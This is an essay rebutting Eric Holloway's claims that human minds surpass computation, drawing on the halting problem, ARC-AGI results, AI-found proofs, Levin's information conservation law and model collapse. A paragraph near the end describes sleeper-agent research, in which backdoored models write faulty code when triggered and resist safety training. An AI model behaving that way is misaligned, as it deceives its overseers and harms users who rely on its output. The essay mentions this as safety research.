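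Mathematicians often write such proofs in Lean, a programming language that accepts a recursive function in a proof only if it comes with a proof that it terminates. An AI that writes correct Lean therefore does what Holloway thought was hard to explain without an oracle, and does so under stricter checking than most human programmers face.

### The analogy with Bell's inequality

In his 2024 article for Mind Matters, Holloway compares his project to the work of the physicist John Bell, who proved a limit on what any "local realist" theory could predict. In such a theory, particles have definite properties before anyone measures them, and a measurement in one place can't affect a distant particle. Experimental results exceeded the limit, so every theory of this kind is false. Holloway hopes to find a similar limit for algorithms and show that people exceed it.

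Bell's limit is a number. In the usual version, one experimenter measures either A or A′ on one particle, and another measures either B or B′ on its distant partner. Each result is +1 or −1. If all four values exist in advance, then

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

One of the two brackets is always 0 and the other is +2 or −2, so the whole expression is +2 or −2, and its average can't be more than 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to 2√2, about 2.83, and experimenters have measured values well above 2. The limit covers every local theory, including those nobody has thought of yet, so experimenters didn't have to test them one by one.

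Holloway gives no upper limit for algorithms' scores. He compares people's 85 percent on a set of puzzles with the best program's 30 percent, but that is only the best result so far. For any fixed set of puzzles, some algorithm scores 100 percent, because a program can contain all the answers. This is his own point about regurgence. Keeping the puzzles secret prevents cheating, but it doesn't lower the highest score an algorithm could get.

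Limiting a program's length does limit which halting problems it can decide. Suppose a program D correctly decides halting for every program of up to N bits. Adding a few instructions to D would give a program that runs all the ones that halt and prints the first string that none of them prints. No program of N bits or fewer prints that string, so the new program must be longer than N bits, and D can't be much shorter than N bits. If people could decide halting for every program up to a length greater than a brain's storage capacity, they would be doing something that no algorithm that fits in a brain can do.

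This would be a good version of Holloway's argument, but people are far below the limit. In 2024 an online collaboration finished determining which Turing machines with two symbols and five states halt when they start on a blank tape. The rules of such a machine fit in fewer than 50 bits, and computers did most of the sorting. A human brain has about a hundred trillion connections. Holloway's suggestion that a mind's possible actions might need too much storage doesn't close this gap, because a small program can produce an enormous range of responses. A pocket calculator can add any two eight-digit numbers without storing the quadrillions of possible sums.

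### ARC-AGI

Holloway's 85 and 30 percent figures are for puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet designed. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Holloway argues that this requires deriving a new principle, so we can model the solver as a halting oracle. He concludes that people's consistent success "strongly suggests" that the mind is not an algorithm.

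His figure for AI was out of date when the article appeared in September 2024. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, had announced a score above 40 percent that July. It has since introduced two harder versions. The human results below come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, and from the organization's account of Astra. The AI scores are for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, as listed in ARC Prize's *Results* on November 20, 2026.

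| Version | People | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97% and 98% (two testers) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two testers solved every puzzle | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People can solve every game | 100% |

The human results for the second and third versions show that people can solve the tasks, but they don't show that an average person solves them all. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal themselves. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2, used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won.

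Astra scored 62.7 percent on the games when the testers' setup let it carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 percent when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning from one turn to the next. ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI, since the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. But both setups are algorithms, and so is GPT-6.2. If consistent success on these puzzles indicated a halting oracle, GPT-6.2 would be one, and no algorithm can be. The inference was weak even in 2024, because Holloway never explained why finding a rule for colored grids would require solving the halting problem. He did write that it "remains to be seen" whether the results would hold up, and they have not.

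### The Riemann hypothesis and other proofs

Holloway's claim looks more plausible in mathematics, because many famous problems, such as Goldbach's conjecture, Ewert's example, depend on whether a search for a counterexample ever stops. In *Non-Computable You*, Marks lists others that a halting oracle would settle, including the Riemann hypothesis and Legendre's conjecture that there is always a prime between consecutive squares. He stresses that no program can be such an oracle.

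He also includes the Collatz conjecture, which doesn't quite fit. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually leads to four if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. A counterexample could be a number whose sequence grows forever, and a program testing that number would never identify it as a counterexample. So the program might run forever whether the conjecture was true or false.

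The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, holds that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and proof were correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files also passed his own checks.

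The proof doesn't make Claude a halting oracle. An oracle would have settled the question, but so would a program that searched through all possible proofs, because it would eventually have found this one. The same is true of proofs that people find. Holloway treats the history of human discovery as evidence that the mind goes beyond computation, but an algorithm now makes discoveries of the same kind, so they can't be evidence of something that no algorithm has.

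Holloway could reply that a human guided the work. Alpöge is an expert who spent months on it, and perhaps he supplied the part that no algorithm could. This reply has some force for this proof, since his contribution is hard to separate from Claude's. But Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts the proof with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

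Other cases involved just as little help. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the prompt told the model to spend at least eight hours on the problem, and that it produced a proof after one hour. The newsletter also describes Anthropic's Claude Fable as "working alone" when it disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026) reports that others had verified the result by the next morning. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, got the solution to one of Paul Erdős's problems from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro.

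An earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis shows what minimal guidance can look like. Someone at Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude failed to solve it, but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. According to MindStudio, a software company, the person mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". If that is the human contribution, a very short program could supply it. In *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said the work showed that AI could do interesting research and not just solve the problems people give it.

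OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids is less useful as evidence. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, reports that 10,000 autonomous agents found a "singularity" in the equations. But *Scientific American* says the solution used a method similar to one that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had used. OpenAI denies that their work influenced the solution.

Holloway does not appear to have commented on any of these results. On his Mind Matters author page, the summary of an earlier article calls the job of discovering novel theorems "quite safe at present". He could still argue that the models only draw out what was already in the human mathematics they learned from, but he would need his other main premise, that computation and chance can't create information.

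## The premises Holloway takes from information theory

Holloway has no equivalent of Bell's limit for the halting problem, but information theory has several theorems stating that processing data cannot increase a certain quantity. If people do increase it, the mind is not an algorithm. Holloway relies most on a theorem by Leonid Levin, a computer scientist at Boston University.

### Levin's law

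The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity, and so do the first million digits of pi, because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

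where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. It is the number of bits we save by describing the strings together. Two separate records of a thousand coin tosses share almost nothing. A record and its copy share about a thousand bits, because a program that prints a string once can print it again at almost no extra cost.

Levin's law is that, for any program A,

I(A(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + a constant that depends on A.

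Running x through A can't add information about y, apart from what A itself contributes. The constant is necessary because A's code could contain y, and the constant can be about as large as A is long. Random data can add k bits of information about y, but the probability is at most about 2⁻ᵏ, or roughly one in a million for 20 bits. Levin first published the version for infinite sequences without proofs. *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (2019) supplies them.

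In his 2019 article for Mind Matters, Holloway draws a conclusion about the mind:

1. No combination of computation and chance is expected to increase the mutual information between two objects.
2. So no program can generate information that wasn't already written into it. It can't discover mathematical truths "outside the limits of its code" or invent devices that the code doesn't imply.
3. People have made many discoveries and inventions that are hard to explain as implicit in the brain or the environment.
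4. The mind therefore has an ability that goes beyond computation and chance.

Holloway thinks a halting oracle would provide this ability. It could find K(x) by trying programs from the shortest up, skipping those that never stop, until one printed x. No algorithm can find K(x) for every x, and Holloway is right that an oracle could break Levin's law.

The trouble starts at the second step. Levin's law limits information about a particular target, y, and Holloway doesn't say what the target is.

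### What a short program can discover

Suppose a program of 1,000 bits lists the theorems of arithmetic. It will print new theorems forever, including many that would surprise the person who wrote it. For the target, take the halting sequence, an infinite string of bits that records which programs stop. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* discusses how to define the information that x holds about this sequence. One definition is the number of bits that a halting oracle would save in describing x, which can't be more than K(x). Since a 1,000-bit program prints the whole list of theorems, the list never holds more than about 1,000 bits of information about which programs stop. (Someone could add information by cutting the list off at a cleverly chosen point, but it would come from the choice of the point.)

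Yet for every program that stops, the list includes a theorem that it stops, because a record of the program's run proves it. The list therefore contains infinitely many correct answers about halting, but they add almost nothing to the mutual information because a short program can produce them all. If the theorem about some program hasn't appeared yet, the list gives no way to tell whether it ever will.

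About 1,000 bits of information would be enough to work out which programs of up to 1,000 bits eventually stop, given unlimited time. The bits would tell us how many of these programs stop. We could run them all in parallel until that many had stopped, and we would then know that the others never will. This would settle Goldbach's conjecture and every other conjecture that a short program can test. People are nowhere near being able to do this, so nothing suggests that they have more information about the halting problem than their brains could hold.

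The "limits of its code" are also much wider than the phrase suggests. The code of a program that searches for proofs implies every theorem that follows from its axioms, so Levin's law does not prevent an AI from proving the Riemann hypothesis, or a person from proving it without an oracle.

Inventions are harder to fit into the argument, because the law doesn't measure how useful a string is and counts everything a system takes in as part of x. A laboratory that measures the melting point of a new alloy gains information that was in neither its computers nor its staff. In the forum thread *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*, Holloway called the environment "pretty uninformative". When another participant asked whether this was a typo, he explained that no algorithm can work out the shortest program that would generate the environment. That is true in general, but astronomers learned a great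 deal from tables of planetary positions without knowing the shortest program that would print them.

### Levin's own conclusion

In *Forbidden Information*, Levin (2013) asked whether people could do what algorithms can't, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He starts from Gödel's hope that mathematicians might eventually settle every clearly posed yes-or-no question, because they keep finding that new axioms are evident, which Gödel thought a machine could not imitate.

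Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out. It shows that no algorithm can consistently extend arithmetic to answer every question, but some tasks that no algorithm can do are easy by other means. For example, no algorithm can keep producing longer and longer strings that can't be compressed to half their length, but anyone can do it by rolling dice. Levin describes an artificial theory that no algorithm can complete, although choosing between pairs of axioms at random completes it with 99 percent probability.

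Levin proved that any consistent set of answers to all n-bit questions in arithmetic contains about n bits of information about one particular sequence, which he compares to a password. His conservation law implies that neither computation nor luck is likely to supply that information.

That still leaves insight, or any other process that might be neither computation nor chance. To cover these, Levin proposes the Independence Postulate. Its first version is in Levin (1984), *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, the paper that Holloway cites for the law. In the 2013 version, X is a sequence that an n-bit mathematical statement defines, and Y is a sequence that someone could locate in the physical world with k bits of instructions, such as an internet address. The postulate is that

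I(X:Y) < k + n + c,

where c is a small constant. X and Y can each be far more complex than this, but they can't have much to do with each other.

Levin applies the postulate to mathematicians as well. He writes that all their publications together have little information about the sequence of all true statements of arithmetic. The publications can still contain any number of new theorems, just as the 1,000-bit program's list does. The history of discovery that Holloway cites is therefore what we would expect if Levin were right.

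To support the postulate, Levin argues that scientists explain complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, which are either deterministic or random. Neither kind creates information about a target. So if a mathematician were an unlimited source of such information, some elementary process with no further explanation would have to produce it. Levin grants that such a source "cannot be ruled out" but assumes that none exists, much as physicists assume that nobody can get power from uniform heat.

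Holloway in effect asserts that such a source exists and that people have access to it. The conservation law is compatible with this claim but doesn't support it. He would need evidence that people exceed the limit, which would require measuring mutual information.

### Can anyone measure it?

Holloway tried to do so in 2018 on Swamidass's forum, Peaceful Science. He wanted to show that the law could be tested in practice and could support intelligent design. The difficulty is that K is non-computable. A compression program gives an upper limit for K(x), since the compressed file and the software that unpacks it together describe x. But mutual information is the sum of two complexities minus a third, so if all three are only upper limits, the result can be too high or too low.

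Holloway measured shared information using Lempel–Ziv compression (LZ), which shortens a file by referring back to earlier patterns in it. In the thread *Eric Holloway*, Swamidass tested this measure on a random string and an exact copy of it, for which the correct result is the full length of the string. Even at a length of 10,000, Holloway's measure detected no shared information in any trial, while Swamidass's own measure, which used the common program gzip, detected some in every trial.

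Holloway replied that LZ takes a long time to start compressing random strings. He estimated from a plot that his measure wouldn't detect the copy until the string reached a length of about 10¹². If each character is one bit, that is 125 gigabytes.

He also found a real flaw in the gzip measure. Gzip makes a random file slightly longer, say by h bits. For two unrelated random strings of n bits, the measure then gives

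(n + h) + (n + h) − (2n + h) = h,

so any two random strings seem to share h bits. Holloway's own measure corrects for this. He argued that it almost always gives zero for two independent random strings, so a positive result could be a sign of real shared information even if it didn't show how much.

This guarantee covers only strings that look like fair coin tosses. Suppose two people each toss the same bent coin and record the results. A compressor that has adapted to the first record may compress the second more, so the records can seem to share a lot of information when they share little more than the coin's bias.

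Holloway called the guarantee "very modest" and conceded that practical measures of mutual information lack some properties of the real one. Swamidass admitted a bug in his code, though fixing it didn't change his results, and he accepted that Holloway's claims were valid in theory. But Swamidass went too far when he argued that the claims must fail in practice because optimal compression is non-computable. Holloway pointed out that Ming Li and Paul Vitányi had used compression to sort data into related groups, which shows that an approximation can be useful. Sorting related files is much easier, though, than showing that a mind has broken Levin's law.

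Another forum participant objected that anything that makes copies creates mutual information. Two fires have much in common, and so do two water molecules, but nobody concludes that a mind designed them. Holloway admitted that this seemed to contradict the law and promised a formal answer. He first argued that if F makes B by copying A, then F must already contain the information in A, so I(F:A) ≥ I(B:A). But a photocopier doesn't contain the information on a page before someone puts the page on the glass.

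Levin's law holds for a different reason. The target has to stay fixed, so if the target is A, the copier's input A already shares all its information with the target. Holloway later gave this answer himself. He conceded that he had applied the law too widely, and that chance and copying can produce unlimited mutual information without a mind if the target isn't independent of the process. This also weakens his case about inventions. An engineer's design fits the world partly because the engineer has observed it, so the design isn't independent of the world.

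### Training and entropy

Holloway (2023), in *Can AI Create its Own Information?*, makes a simpler argument with Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable a random source is. Applying a function to a random variable can't increase its entropy, because a function can turn two different inputs into the same output but can't turn one input into two outputs. Let D be the training data, T the training process and G the process by which the trained model generates text. Then

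H(G(T(D))) ≤ H(T(D)) ≤ H(D).

Holloway concludes that AI never creates new information, and that the singularity will therefore never happen.

The inequality holds only if training and generation involve no randomness. Developers usually start training from random settings, and chatbots choose their words partly at random. If the random numbers come from a physical source R, the limit rises to H(D) + H(R), and the output can have more entropy than the data. But entropy is a poor measure of intelligence because, as Holloway wrote in *Could Our Minds Be Bigger Than Even a Multiverse?* (2024), an article has the same entropy as gibberish of the same length. A limit on entropy therefore doesn't stop a system from getting better at solving problems.

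Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the program AlphaZero to show that the classical measures of information, Shannon's and Kolmogorov's, ignore the work of calculation. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself. The rules and the learning procedure are short, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained program contains almost no information, yet it plays better than any human. Someone with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from AlphaZero's games, because they could work out the consequences of the rules immediately.

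Finzi and colleagues propose "epiplexity" as a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They tested it with three simple programs, each of which repeatedly updates a row of 64 cells by a fixed rule. Language models were given a random starting row and had to predict the row after 48 updates. The models quickly mastered the first rule, which gave them little to learn, and made no progress on the second, whose results looked random. On the third, they kept improving as they trained and picked up a lot of structure. The programs were almost identical in length, so how much there is to learn from a program's output depends on more than the information in its code.

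The training data doesn't have to stay fixed either. An AI system can run experiments and add the results to D, as people do.

Holloway also appeals to model collapse, the decline that can occur when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. In the Mind Matters podcast episode *AI Language Models* (2025), he says that AI systems trained this way are "provably always going to go downhill", while human artists keep improving with practice. AlphaZero is a counterexample, since it improved by training on its own games. The rules of chess determined who had won, so it had a reliable signal of which moves to learn from.

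Model collapse is a real problem for text and images. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls it inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but reports that it can be reduced by keeping real data in the training set and adding to it. Collapse may also be very slow. *Position* (2025) analyzes a simple model that draws samples from a distribution, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. An outcome missing from one round's samples never comes back, so eventually only one outcome is left. But the expected number of rounds before that happens grows in proportion to the number of samples per round, and with a billion samples it would be in the billions.

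Developers can also filter the output before they train on it. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), earlier experiments found that synthetic data that passed a check could work much better than unchecked data and, in some settings, better than the full set of human-written data. The check may bring in information from outside the model, but it doesn't require a person. A program can test code or check a proof.

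In *Can AI Really Start Doing Evil Stuff All By Itself?* (2024), Holloway uses model collapse to dismiss fears of autonomous, malicious AI. He was responding to research on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when given certain trigger words. Further safety training did little to stop them. Holloway argues that an AI left to itself decays into gibberish, so it depends on people for all its information, and any evil in it is ours. But a model doesn't have to train on its own output to do harm. The sleeper agents could write faulty code when triggered, without any further training, and the code would have been just as faulty if all the information in them had come from people.

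### Is the universe too small to write a paragraph?

Holloway and Marks apply a similar idea to the origin of the mind in their chapter of *Minding the Brain*. In an excerpt (Holloway and Marks, 2024, *Programmers*), they grant that the chance of randomly typing one particular text is the wrong thing to calculate, since a creative person could have written many others. They instead ask how likely random typing is to produce *any* meaningful phrase, and generously count any sequence of dictionary words as meaningful.

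Mind Matters' *Can Evolutionary Processes Take Credit for Human Creativity?* (2025) gives their estimate of the universe's capacity, 10²⁴⁴ bits, which they reached by counting the smallest meaningful units of space and time. That is enough to produce at random a meaningful phrase of at most 268 characters, using the 26 letters and the space. Adding 10¹⁰⁰⁰ parallel universes raises the limit to only 1,380 characters.

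The figures are roughly consistent. There are 27ᴸ strings of L characters, so 10²⁴⁴ attempts are enough to find one particular string of about 170 characters. Accepting any sequence of dictionary words raises the length to 268 characters, which implies that each extra character makes success about eight times less likely. At that rate, another 10¹⁰⁰⁰ universes would add only about 1,100 characters.

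But the calculation applies only to typing characters at random. A program that picks words at random from a dictionary and puts spaces between them will, on its first attempt, produce 268 characters of text that is meaningful by Holloway and Marks's definition. A dictionary of 50,000 words takes up about half a megabyte.

In *Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys*, Kontoyiannis (2025) calculates how much such constraints matter. He compares a monkey that hits keys at random with an "educated" one that types at random but produces only statistically typical English. To type the line "Better three hours too soon than a minute too late", the first monkey would need 2.7 × 10⁶³ years on average and the second 73,000. The educated monkey would still need 10⁴²²⁷⁷ years to type *Hamlet*. But Holloway and Marks ask whether a monkey can type anything meaningful, and the educated monkey does so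 immediately.

Holloway considers a version of this objection in his 2024 article on the multiverse. He accepts that text becomes far more probable if each step depends on earlier ones. But he replies that dependence helps only if it favors the right results, and that arranging this requires even more information than the text contains. He concludes that our minds are bigger than all the multiverses put together.

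His first point is correct, and the second can be too. The dictionary contains more information than a single phrase. But Holloway confuses the number of attempts a blind search needs with the amount of information a mind must hold. By his own rule, finding N bits by chance takes about 2ᴺ attempts, so 10²⁴⁴ attempts correspond to about 810 bits, or roughly 100 bytes. The dictionary is thousands of times larger than that and still fits easily on a phone.

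Holloway and Marks could answer that something must have supplied the dictionary. They call such guidance "active information", and Marks compares it to hearing "warmer" or "colder" while looking for an Easter egg hidden in Wyoming. But people get their words from other people, and natural selection gives similar feedback whenever one variant leaves more offspring than another. To show that evolution could not have produced a brain capable of writing, Holloway and Marks would have to estimate what selection and learning can produce, and their figures for random typing don't do that.
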